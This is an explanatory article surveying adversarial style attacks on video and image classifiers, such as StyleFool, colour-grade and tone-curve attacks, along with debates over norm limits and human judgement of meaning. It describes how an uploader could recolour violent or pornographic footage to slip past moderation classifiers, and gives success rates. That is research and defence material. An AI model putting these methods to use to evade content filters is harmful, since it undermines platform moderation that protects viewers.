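# Changes of style as adversarial attacks on video classifiers: colour grading, camera effects and style transfer

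## What is an adversarial video, and what counts as its style?

An adversarial video is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a video classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. A video classifier is a model that takes a clip (a short run of frames) and returns a label, usually the action shown. In *StyleFool*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) took a clip of a person blowing out candles, gave it the colours and textures of a picture from another video, and then adjusted the pixels slightly. The classifier labels the new clip as flute playing, although they say a viewer still sees someone blowing out candles.

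Most attacks on classifiers change the pixels by amounts too small to notice. An attack on style can make larger changes. Viewers may well notice that the clip looks warmer, darker or grainier than usual, but the attacker relies on them not to care.

The worry is mainly about systems that screen or monitor video. People upload far more footage than human moderators can watch, so platforms rely on classifiers. Cao and colleagues consider an uploader who alters a violent or pornographic video until the classifier passes it as harmless. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well video classifiers withstand attack, adds surveillance and sports analysis, where an attacker might want the system to record a different action from the one that took place.

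A style attack suits someone uploading a video better than someone trying to evade surveillance. Uploaders have the file, can spend as long as they like altering it, and need the footage to stay watchable. Colour filters are also so common on uploaded videos that another would hardly stand out. An intruder usually doesn't have the recording and would have to change the light in the room. However, Cao and colleagues tested classifiers that name everyday actions such as archery and haircuts, not a working moderation system, so applying their results to a platform's filter is an argument by analogy.

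### From frames to a label

A computer stores a clip as a four-dimensional array of numbers, with T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, and C colour channels per pixel. C is normally 3, for red, green and blue, and in ordinary video files each number runs from 0 to 255. C3D, a classifier that Tran, Bourdev and colleagues introduced in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014), takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers. At 25 frames per second, that is less than two thirds of a second of footage.

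The classifier is a function f that turns this array into K scores, one for each label on its list. A last step called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores are positive and add up to 1. For example, if a classifier has only three labels and gives a clip raw scores of 2.0 for blowing candles, 1.0 for playing flute and 0.1 for shaving, softmax turns these into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier returns the top label, blowing candles, with a confidence of 0.66. If an attacker raises the raw flute score to 2.1, the label changes to playing flute, even though its confidence is only 0.49, against 0.44 for blowing candles. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of clips on which they tie for first place, and an attack moves a clip across such a boundary.

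For longer videos, researchers usually run the classifier on several clips and average the scores; Tran and colleagues averaged ten clips per video. Cao and colleagues instead cut their videos into separate 16-frame pieces for C3D. Their success rates against that model therefore apply to very short clips, and an attack on a ten-second upload would have to still fool the classifier after the scores were averaged.

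### Models and datasets

C3D is a 3D convolutional network that slides small filters over the clip. Each filter covers three by three pixels across three frames, so it can respond to movement as well as to patterns in a single frame. Carreira and Zisserman's I3D (*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, 2017) starts from an image classifier and repeats its two-dimensional filters along the time axis. Video transformers, such as TimeSformer and Video Swin, cut the clip into patches and compute how much each patch should contribute to the representation of the others. Video-language models connect a visual encoder (a network that turns frames into lists of features) to a language model, and generate text answers to questions about a video.

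The experiments mostly use three datasets. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, such as "Blowing Candles" and "Playing Flute", and the clips average about seven seconds (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, *UCF101*, 2012). HMDB-51 has just under 7,000 clips of 51 actions, taken from films as well as the web. Kinetics-400 is much larger, with 400 actions and at least 400 clips of each, every clip from a different YouTube video. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, by Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, describes a 2020 edition with 700 actions and at least 700 clips of each.

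Each clip in Kinetics normally has one label, even when two would be correct. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) gives the example of someone texting while driving a car, where both actions are Kinetics classes. An attack that changed the classifier's prediction for such a clip from "driving a car" to "texting" would count as a success, although the new label is also correct.

These datasets are still in use. *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026) tests on all three. But they do not all measure the same skill. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) classes Kinetics-400 as a test of "appearance understanding" and uses datasets such as Something-Something v2 to test the understanding of motion. If appearance is a strong clue to the right answer on Kinetics, changing it probably does more damage there than on a test of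 motion.

C3D and I3D are old models. I3D reached 74.2% accuracy on Kinetics-400 in 2017, whereas *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* reports 86.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder from 2026, and 2.4 points more for its own model. The 30 classifiers in VCR-Bench range from C3D to recent systems such as VideoMAEv2 and InternVideo2. Plinskiy and colleagues ran attacks on 100 Kinetics-400 videos, and the average success rate was above 60% for 15 of the 19 models with reported results. UniFormerV2 had the best accuracy on unaltered videos, 86.7%, but the attacks still succeeded against it 68.9% of the time on average. Most of the attacks made small pixel changes, so these figures are only weak evidence about changes to colour or light.

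Developers also reuse openly available video encoders, which Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Pretrain to Pain* are now part of many specialised models and multimodal language models. An attacker can therefore get a copy of part of the target. *Knowledge is Power* (2026) applies the multimodal language models Video-LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL to action recognition, and Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, report growing use of such systems in content moderation and video analytics. A video-language model typically samples a limited number of frames, encodes them, compresses the result and passes it to the language model with the user's question.

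The choice of encoder greatly affects what reaches the language model. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a model with SigLIP, an encoder for still images, scored 19.7 points lower than one with the video encoder V-JEPA on questions about direction of movement, and 11.5 points lower on fine actions, after the same basic training. Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, tested 19 language models that take video, including GPT and Claude models, and found them vulnerable to adversarial videos, though larger models within a family were generally less vulnerable.

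### What the attacker wants and knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term evasion attack for altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Here, x is the original clip, y₀ is its correct label and x_adv is the altered clip. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier f returns any wrong label, so that f(x_adv) ≠ y₀. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x_adv) = y_t, where y_t is a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. The candle clip came from an untargeted attack, which pushed it away from "blowing candles" and across the classifier's boundary into flute playing, a label the attacker had not chosen.

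Both formulas leave out half of the definition, which is that the correct label of x_adv must still be y₀. Testing f cannot establish this, because f is the classifier under attack, so a person has to look at the video.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked videos that the model mislabels as the attacker intended. Plinskiy and colleagues compute it only over videos that the model labelled correctly before the attack. This restriction matters because models also make mistakes on unaltered videos. In the tests for *StyleFool*, C3D correctly labelled only 67.1% of unaltered HMDB-51 clips, so an untargeted success rate that counted every clip would be about a third even without an attack.

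Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradient. For each of the 602,112 numbers in a C3D clip, the gradient gives which way to change it and how strongly a small change affects the scores. NIST studies such attackers because they show the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs. Each submission of a video to read its output is a query, and many black-box attacks use queries to test how small changes affect the scores. Cao and colleagues gave their attacker the top label and its confidence, with a limit of 300,000 queries per video. A real uploader might learn much less, perhaps only whether the video stayed up.

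In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial video without querying the target, using a different model called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. Li, Ni and Pang explain in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) that this approach depends on the two models having similar decision boundaries. If the boundaries are far apart, a clip that crosses the surrogate's may not cross the target's. Lu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using an open encoder as the surrogate, since the target may contain the same encoder or a lightly retrained copy of it.

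### How big is a change?

Many attacks come with a cap on how far the pixels may move, and a cap needs a measure of distance. Take a picture of three grey pixels with the values (100, 150, 200), and suppose an attacker changes it to (103, 146, 200). The change, usually written δ, is (3, −4, 0). There are two common ways to measure its size:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs. Here it is 4.
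- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

The norm ball of radius ε around a clip is the set of all clips within distance ε of it. A norm-bounded attack, which many papers call restricted, has to find its adversarial video inside that ball. With an l-infinity limit of 8, each of the three pixels can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, so the ball is a cube, whereas an l2 limit of 8 gives a sphere. The change (8, 8, 8) is at a corner of the cube, but its l2 norm is 13.9, so it lies well outside the sphere.

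Plinskiy and colleagues limit their white-box attacks to an l-infinity norm of 8/255, or 8 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Changing all 602,112 values in a C3D clip by 8 levels gives an l2 norm of about 6,200, so an l2 limit is hard to interpret without knowing the clip's size.

Brightening the three pixels by a fifth gives (120, 180, 240). This is roughly what the brightness control on a television does, and the picture is otherwise the same. But the l-infinity norm of the change is 40, five times the limit, and the l2 norm is about 54. A norm ball small enough to exclude visible noise also excludes most of the everyday adjustments people make to their own videos.

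Attacks with no such limit are called unrestricted. Their results must instead look natural or keep their meaning, which is much harder to check. A few lines of code can confirm that a change stays under 8 levels, and a change that small rarely alters what a person sees in the clip, but naturalness and meaning require human judges. Some attacks combine the two approaches. *StyleFool*, for example, restyles the clip with no pixel limit, then applies a norm limit to the final adjustment, measured from the restyled clip rather than the original.

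### What counts as style

A style change alters how a scene looks (its colour, light, texture, or the marks that a lens or sensor leaves) without changing the correct label. Different kinds of style change alter the video's pixel array x in different ways, where x(t, h, w) is the colour of the pixel at row h and column w of frame t.

The simplest change of style is a global colour change, which applies one rule g to every pixel of every frame, so the new clip is g(x(t, h, w)). Colour grading, the adjustment of colour, contrast and brightness that film editors do, usually works this way. If a grade sets brightness and contrast separately for each of the three colour channels, the attacker has six numbers to adjust, compared with 602,112 in a pixel-by-pixel attack on C3D. The attacker has far less freedom, but each of the six numbers can greatly change the whole clip.

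Lighting can also change over time. The same rule then applies to every pixel in a frame, but the rule changes from one frame to the next. An example is a(t) · x(t, h, w), where a(t) scales the brightness of frame t. The video flickers if a(t) rises and falls rapidly, and the scene gradually darkens if a(t) falls slowly.

Lenses and sensors add effects that can depend on a pixel's position or its surroundings. Vignetting darkens the corners of the frame, which is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by a factor that decreases with distance from the centre. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, or of nearby frames for motion blur. Sensor noise adds a small random amount to every pixel value.

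A change of texture can't be described by a formula as short as these. Style transfer software re-renders the whole video so that its colour and texture statistics match those of a chosen style image, which may change the grain of skin, cloth and walls. Of the four kinds of change, this one gives the attacker the most freedom and is the most likely to look odd.

Pasting a patch into the picture or splicing in extra frames is not a change of style in this sense, even if viewers would ignore it. Recolouring is a change of style only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, which depends on the question the classifier has to answer. For example, recolouring does not affect whether someone is blowing out candles, but it can change whether a traffic light means stop.

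## What separates a change of style from a change of meaning?

A hue shift that changes a traffic light from stop to go does not change the label of a juggling clip, because people don't identify juggling by the colour of the balls. The same rule changes the pixels in both clips, so no one can tell from the rule alone whether a change is one of style or meaning.

Whether a change is non-semantic depends on the task, which is the question together with the list of permitted answers. As a working definition, a change is non-semantic if competent viewers would still give the clip the same label. Competent viewers know what the labels mean, watch at normal speed and can replay the clip. They should see only the altered version, because someone who has just watched the original already knows the answer.

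*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents human viewers as a labelling oracle O, a function that returns the true label of any input, or a special "garbage" value if people cannot label it. If x is the original clip and x_adv is the altered one, the change is non-semantic when O(x_adv) = O(x), and semantic when O(x_adv) is a different label. The garbage value covers cases such as a clip that an attacker has darkened until it is black. That clip is not an adversarial video, whatever label the classifier gives it, because it no longer has a correct label.

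Whether a change of style also changes the meaning depends as much on the list of labels as on the question. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, point out that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, has both "screen" and "television", as well as 130 breeds of dog. Recolouring a white dog brown may change the breed that viewers name, although they all still see a dog. The paper sorts the labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and its attack is designed to push the prediction into a different group. Mistaking a dog for a vehicle is a more convincing error than confusing two breeds.

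### Two uses of "semantic"

The literature uses "semantic" in ways that seem contradictory. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) applies the term to images with heavily shifted colours that still show the same object, so "semantic" describes what survives the attack. The altered image x* must satisfy Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where x is the original image, Ω is the human vision system and F is the classifier. *StyleFool*, by Cao and colleagues, calls a similar kind of change "non-semantic", referring to the information that the attacker alters, which the paper says will not confuse viewers. Both attacks are meant to change the classifier's answer without changing the viewer's.

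Other papers use "semantic" in further ways. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation as "semantic perturbations", so the word there covers properties of a picture that have everyday names. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic perturbation" for an edit that removes a tennis ball from a photograph. A reader who meets the term in a title has to check whether the authors intend the edit to change the viewer's answer.

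### Substitutes for asking viewers

A viewer cannot judge every new colour a program tries, so researchers have looked for conditions that are easier to apply.

Hosseini and Poovendran base their criterion on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name new objects by shape more than by colour. A picture with the same shapes in new colours should therefore keep its label. To preserve the shapes, they describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the red, green and blue levels, and change only hue and saturation. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, also require the same shapes and layout, but want the colours to look natural as well.

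The traffic light shows that the same shapes can carry a different label. Keeping the value constant also doesn't always preserve the shapes. Suppose a punching bag with the colour (200, 0, 0) hangs in front of a grey wall with the colour (200, 200, 200). Both have a value of 200, so if an attacker removes all the saturation, the bag also becomes (200, 200, 200) and disappears into the wall. Hosseini and Poovendran look for small saturation shifts, which makes this unlikely, but then the shape is preserved because the shift is small, not because the value is constant. Requiring the shapes to stay the same is also too strict for video, since a slight loss of focus alters every outline but rarely changes the label a person would give.

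Another approach is to require that the result could pass for real footage. *RetouchUAA* (Xie, He and Fang, 2023) steers its altered photographs towards the look of 25,000 professionally retouched ones, because people readily accept that kind of editing. *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a clip could pass for real. Naturalness is whether its colours and textures fit what people expect of the world, and realness is whether it seems to come straight from a camera, with almost no trace of editing. Genuine footage of an actor in green make-up might do well on realness and badly on naturalness.

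How natural an altered image looks does not determine its label. Green skin looks wrong on a person blowing out candles, but viewers still recognise the action. A traffic light changed from red to green looks normal but has a new label. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude some computer-generated images from their definition because the images look natural but may belong to a different class from the original.

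Whether an attacker needs plausible footage depends on who is watching. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by what they have to preserve. Some need only a "non-suspicious" input, which can be anything that looks real to a human observer. Others need a "content-preserving" change to a particular input, and may alter it as visibly as they like. The paper's example of the second kind is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The audience knows the stream is pirated and will tolerate odd cropping as long as it can enjoy the fight.

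The boxing match also shows that keeping the label is only a minimum. If the picture were so blurred that viewers could recognise boxing but couldn't follow the punches, the label would still be correct, but people would stop watching. Gilmer and colleagues also require more than the correct label. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. They do not require the result to be indistinguishable from the original, and they could not find a convincing real system where an attacker would need it to be. Cao and colleagues did make indistinguishability an aim of *StyleFool*, although an uploader who only has to get past a filter can manage without it.

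A neural network could also stand in for the viewers. An image network such as VGG-19 converts a frame into features, and the distance between the features before and after an edit measures how much the frame has changed. Style transfer software already uses such distances to preserve a frame's content, and they are fast enough to compute thousands of times during an attack. However, the distance may stay small even when the meaning changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that the feature layers of ordinary networks are often too invariant, so inputs with different true labels can have nearly the same features.

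They also prove a limit that applies to any distance. A distance is aligned with the viewers if every clip is closer to all the clips that share its label than to any clip with another label. Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier by taking one known example of each label, measuring how far a new clip is from each, and returning the label of the nearest. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof only covers distances that never make a mistake. An imperfect distance can still reject candidates that have obviously gone wrong, but it can't guarantee that the rest are valid.

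### Hard cases

Under the same-label rule, most of the hard cases become questions about the task.

| Change | A question whose answer survives | A question whose answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Skin turns green | Is this person getting a haircut? | Does this patient have jaundice? |
| A red punching bag loses its red | Is someone hitting a punching bag? | Which of the two bags is the red one? |
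| Day turns to night | Is someone throwing a javelin? | What time of day is it? |
| A playing field or court gets a new colour | Are they playing tennis? | Is the court clay or grass? |
| Blur hides the ball | Is this a tennis match? | Did the ball land out? |
| Someone adds a logo | Is someone juggling? | Who sponsors the event? |

In *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos*, Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz (2018) took five Kinetics clips and trained a small network on each to lower I3D's five highest scores while changing the pixels as little as possible. In one clip, a child kicks a punching bag, and the attack removed the red from the bag. I3D's label changed from "punching bag", with a confidence of 0.92, to "breakdancing", with 0.97. A grey punching bag is still a punching bag, so the change is non-semantic for this task. Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz suggest that I3D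 failed to recognise the bag because punching bags are so often red.

In Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz's other clips, it is less clear that only the style changed. In a scuba-diving clip, the attack blurred the picture and removed red light from some frames, and I3D classified the result as "smoking hookah". The researchers concede that the blur makes the frames look smokier. In another clip, blurred legs make a man mowing a lawn seem to slide a little, and I3D classified it as "tobogganing". In a third, removing the blue from the sky makes two people at a javelin throw look slightly more like skaters on a rink, and I3D classified it as "ice skating". The researchers judged by eye that the original action was still recognisable in each clip, but they already knew what the clips showed. A viewer who didn't know might agree about the javelin throw but hesitate over the scuba diver.

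Neither green skin nor a recoloured playing field changes the correct label for the action in a video. The main difference is that green skin bothers viewers more. Cao and colleagues developed *LocalStyleFool* partly because *StyleFool* sometimes gave people green skin, which they call "counterfactual". They say a playing field restyled by *LocalStyleFool* looks as if it had merely been renovated. *ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, goes further and doesn't recolour people at all.

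Blur removes evidence, so a blurred video keeps its label only if a viewer can still identify the action from what remains. Rackets and a net are enough to identify tennis. But Kinetics has separate labels for throwing a baseball and throwing a softball, and a viewer who can't see the ball may have no way to choose between them. Turning day into night has the same effect once the picture is dark enough. In both cases the viewer's answer is "I can't tell", which is the oracle's garbage value. The attacker has then failed to preserve the meaning, even though no other label has become correct.

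Adding a logo to a video of juggling doesn't change the label "juggling", but it does add something to the scene, so like a pasted patch it is not a change of style. Usage varies, though. Cao and colleagues group an attack that uses a restyled logo with attacks that change style, and list patches separately. They also object that some patches are large enough to cover the action, in which case the label may no longer apply.

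### Why a norm ball draws the wrong line

A norm ball leaves out many harmless changes, such as turning up the brightness. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People would barely notice, but for most pictures this is a large change in any lp norm. In a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, every value away from the edge changes by the full 255 levels.

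A norm ball can also contain changes that alter the true label. Suppose a traffic light's lamp covers 4 by 4 pixels in a C3D clip, and an edit turns it from pure red, (255, 0, 0), to pure green, (0, 255, 0), in all 16 frames. This changes two channels of 256 pixels by 255 levels each, so the l2 norm of the change is √(256 × 2 × 255²), or about 5,770. Changing every value in the clip by 8 levels is hard to see but has a larger l2 norm, about 6,200. An l2 ball large enough to include that faint change therefore also includes the change from stop to go. An l-infinity limit of 8 would exclude the new lamp colour, which changes some values by 255.

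The same is true of photographs. When Jacobsen and colleagues removed the tennis ball from a photograph, the l2 change was 23.2, smaller than the 24.3 for a nearly imperceptible change to the whole photograph. They admit this case is ambiguous, because the photograph contains a second object. Tramèr and colleagues give clearer examples. In one, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, then added random noise of exactly the same l2 norm to the original, and the noise was invisible. They expect this in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change. Many actions in video depend on a ball, a phone or a cigarette that fills a tiny part of the frame.

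A low l-infinity limit makes a change of meaning less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which a pattern that changed pixel values by at most 16 levels out of 255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. ImageNet has labels for both cats and shower curtains.

### Classifiers that ignore too much

Most work on adversarial examples concerns classifiers whose output changes when it should stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues study the opposite error, in which the output stays the same when it should change. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input x* that the classifier labels the same as the original x, f(x*) = f(x), although a viewer would label it differently, O(x*) ≠ O(x).

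They illustrate this with a classifier for handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes faint noise, so the classifier withstands most changes smaller than half the pixel range. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes just below the rounding threshold. People see a 4, but the rounded image is the same as before, so the classifier still answers 1.

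Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens with more serious classifiers, using MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program found a similar-looking digit of another class and moved the pixels towards it, within a norm limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With an l-infinity limit of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label for 37% of the altered digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and the viewers reached that level of agreement on a new label for 88% of these.

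The team tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee on the 100 program-made digits. The guarantee was that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change within the 0.4 limit could make the classifier give an answer other than the original label. On the program-made digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels that people now gave them only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, agreement with people's labels fell to 12%. The proof behind the guarantee was correct, but some changes within the limit turned one digit into another, and the classifier had learned to ignore those changes.

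No choice of radius solves this when some changes that keep the true label lie further from the clip than some that alter it, as the traffic light and the brightness control show. Let ε* be the distance from a clip to the nearest clip with a different true label. If the classifier is robust only within a radius smaller than ε*, changes beyond that radius that keep the true label can still fool it. If the radius is larger than ε*, the classifier must give the same output despite at least one change of meaning.

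An l-infinity ball needs a radius of about 40 levels to include a brightening by a fifth. Tramèr and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that changes of about 25 levels can reliably mislead people about the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. A developer who enlarged the ball to cover ordinary colour grading could therefore train the classifier to ignore differences that people rely on. The exact figures won't carry over to video, where viewers have larger frames and movement to help them recognise what they see.

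### Does every check need people?

Supporters of norm limits can object that a rule that needs human judges is impractical, because viewers cost money and disagree with each other. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the broad definition of an adversarial example has been hard to work with because it relies on the oracle, and say researchers adopted small perturbations for this reason.

However, norm limits also rely on people, because someone has to choose ε. A limit is a fair stand-in for meaning only if every change within it leaves the true label the same. The digit experiment had 40 people look at digits and found that a limit with a published guarantee failed this test, which computing norms had not revealed.

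Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with human judges, in which attackers could submit any picture to classifiers that had to tell birds from bicycles. At least three people would examine each picture, and it would count only if all of them were certain what it showed. Defenders could appeal to a review board, and the organisers would publish every judgement. Requiring unanimity deliberately excludes borderline pictures. A similar rule for style attacks might disqualify the scuba diver in what could be smoke, so reported success rates would probably fall, but the remaining successes would be hard to dispute.

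Having people watch the clips would take little time. A program may try tens of thousands of versions of a clip during an attack, but viewers need to see only the final one. If five people each watched 100 ten-second clips, they would spend about 83 minutes in total.

People can also approve a whole family of changes in advance. Jacobsen and colleagues assumed that small rotations and shifts don't change a digit's label, then checked this with viewers. Shamsabadi and colleagues based the colours that *ColorFool* allows for sky, plants and water on those that people recommended for grey pictures. A colour grade with six adjustable numbers suits this approach because testers could show viewers its most extreme settings. But the viewers' approval would apply only to the task and kind of clip tested, so finding a range of hues safe for a hundred juggling clips would not show that it is safe for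 traffic lights.

Disagreement among viewers is a more serious difficulty than cost. Jacobsen and colleagues tested an attack that changed only a few pixels. At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 digits and on the original label for 34, but viewers reached no consensus on the other 18. Every viewer had labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly, so the alterations must have caused nearly all of this disagreement. Actions are vaguer than digits, and because Kinetics has separate labels for "drinking beer" and "tasting beer", two people could easily differ over an unaltered clip. A fair test would show the original clips to one group of viewers and the altered clips to another, and compare how often each group gives the correct label.

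## How can colour grading alone mislead a classifier?

A colour grade applies the same rule, g, to every pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, contrast this with the usual attack, which adds a separate amount to each pixel:

- Pixel-by-pixel attack: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)
- Colour grade: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (g(x₁), …, g(xₙ))

A colour grade changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way. It therefore can't add speckles to an evenly painted wall, and it leaves outlines in place unless it turns two different colours into one. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that this uniformity lets an attacker make larger changes before people notice.

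A simple grade also has few settings to search. An attacker who tries every combination of 20 hue shifts and 20 saturation shifts tests 400 grades, a small fraction of the 300,000 queries that Cao and colleagues allowed for each video in *StyleFool*.

Most colour grades lower a classifier's accuracy only slightly, but a grade fitted to the picture and the model can lower it far more. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, applied two popular Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8% respectively. They then used a program to find grades that stayed close to the look of each filter but fooled the classifier, and accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

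The main methods for finding such grades date from 2018 to 2022, and their inventors tested them on still images, not video. The methods differ in how freely they can change the colours and how they keep the result plausible.

### Random shifts of hue and saturation

The attack by Hosseini and Poovendran, which later papers call SAE or SemanticAdv, has only two settings. The first shifts every pixel's hue by the same amount around the colour wheel, which runs from red through green and blue back to red on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of one third turns a red pixel of (200, 50, 50) into a green one of (50, 200, 50) but leaves grey pixels grey. The second setting makes every colour more or less vivid.

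The attack shifts an image's hue by δ_H and its saturation by δ_S, looking for the smallest |δ_S| that changes the classifier's label when combined with some δ_H. It searches by trial and error, with up to N = 1,000 trials per image. On trial i, counting from zero, it picks δ_H from the whole colour wheel and δ_S from the range −i/N to i/N. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and the attack tries large saturation shifts only if smaller ones fail. It doesn't limit the hue shift, so it can turn a face green.

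Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on VGG16, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the first trial succeeded on more than 14% of the images. The targeted version succeeded only 35.4% of the time, so an attacker could reach about three of the nine wrong labels for a typical image.

The 5.7% is a worst-case figure, because the model fails if even one of 1,000 trials fools it. Suppose each random grade had a 0.5% chance of fooling the classifier, independently of the others. The classifier would then be right on 99.5% of randomly graded images, but 1,000 trials would have a 99.3% chance of finding a grade that fools it. Real trials aren't independent, but a model can still classify images correctly under nearly every grade and do badly in this test.

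### An optimised recolouring function

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, can change each colour differently. It places a grid of points in colour space and gives each point a new colour. For a colour between grid points, it interpolates between the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding cube.

Their main version uses CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 settings, which is sixteen times the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. If few pixels share a colour, a grade this flexible could come close to changing each pixel separately. The grade's plausibility therefore depends on two further limits.

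The first limit caps how far any colour can move. In the version that works directly on red, green and blue, the cap is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255, three times the usual limit of 8 for pixel-by-pixel attacks. The second limit is a penalty when neighbouring colours move differently, so if green gets lighter, yellow-green should too. Laidlaw and Feizi also kept the grid coarse in the lightness direction, because a finer one could turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

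ReColorAdv is a white-box attack that minimises

margin + 0.05 × roughness

where roughness is the total difference in movement between neighbouring grid points. The margin is the correct label's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other label. In the earlier example with raw scores of 2.0 for blowing candles and 1.0 for playing flute, the margin is 1.0, and the label changes once it drops below zero. The attack follows the gradient for 300 steps.

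The accuracy of ResNet-32, another image classifier, fell from 92.2% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10. The red, green and blue version lowered accuracy to 5.9% but left noticeable bright green patches. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a classifier that first converts every image to black and white, and its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 4.1%. Changes in brightness alone were therefore enough to fool it.

An attacker can also combine a colour grade with small pixel changes. Against a classifier trained to resist such pixel changes, ReColorAdv alone reduced accuracy to 59.2%, pixel changes of up to 8 levels alone reduced it to 53.6%, and the two together reduced it to 22.0%.

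### Bending a tone curve

Photo editors such as Photoshop have a "curves" tool, which plots new brightness against old and lets the user bend the line. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack called ACE, and later revised it as AdvCF. The curve consists of K straight segments of equal width, and segment i has a weight θᵢ that sets how far the curve rises across it. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 that falls in segment k, the new value is

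F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (K·x − (k − 1))·θₖ

where the weights add up to 1. AdvCF lets them have any total and divides each by the sum, which gives the same curve.

With four segments weighted 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, a pixel value of 0.60 is in the third segment, which runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The first two segments contribute 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. The pixel is 4 × 0.60 − 2 = 0.4 of the way across the third, which adds 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The new value is 0.54.

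On the usual 0–255 scale, the pixel drops by about 15 levels, from 153 to about 138, almost twice the common limit of 8. The same curve darkens the shadows, increases the contrast in the midtones and leaves values above 0.75 unchanged. Photographers routinely make adjustments like this. Since no weight is negative, the curve can't make a darker value brighter than a lighter one in the same channel.

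If every weight equals 1/K, the picture doesn't change. ACE therefore minimises the margin plus a penalty, λ·Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)², for moving the weights away from 1/K. In the example, the squared differences add up to 0.02, so with the paper's λ of 5 the penalty is 0.1. Instead of using a penalty, AdvCF limits each weight to between 1/K and ε/K before the division. With ε = 16, the steepest segment can be up to 16 times as steep as the flattest, which allows very strong changes. Zhao and colleagues say the range needn't be tight, because pixels with similar values still change in similar ways.

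The main experiments used K = 64, which gives the attacker 192 settings because each of the three colour channels has its own curve. On 1,000 photographs in the style of ImageNet, ACE fooled the classifier Inception-V3 93.2% of the time and AdvCF 88.7%. AdvCF's images transferred better. Those made for Inception-V3 fooled a second classifier, ResNet50, 35.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for ACE. But ACE's transfer figures cover only images on which the two models agreed before the attack, so part of the gap may come from which images were counted.

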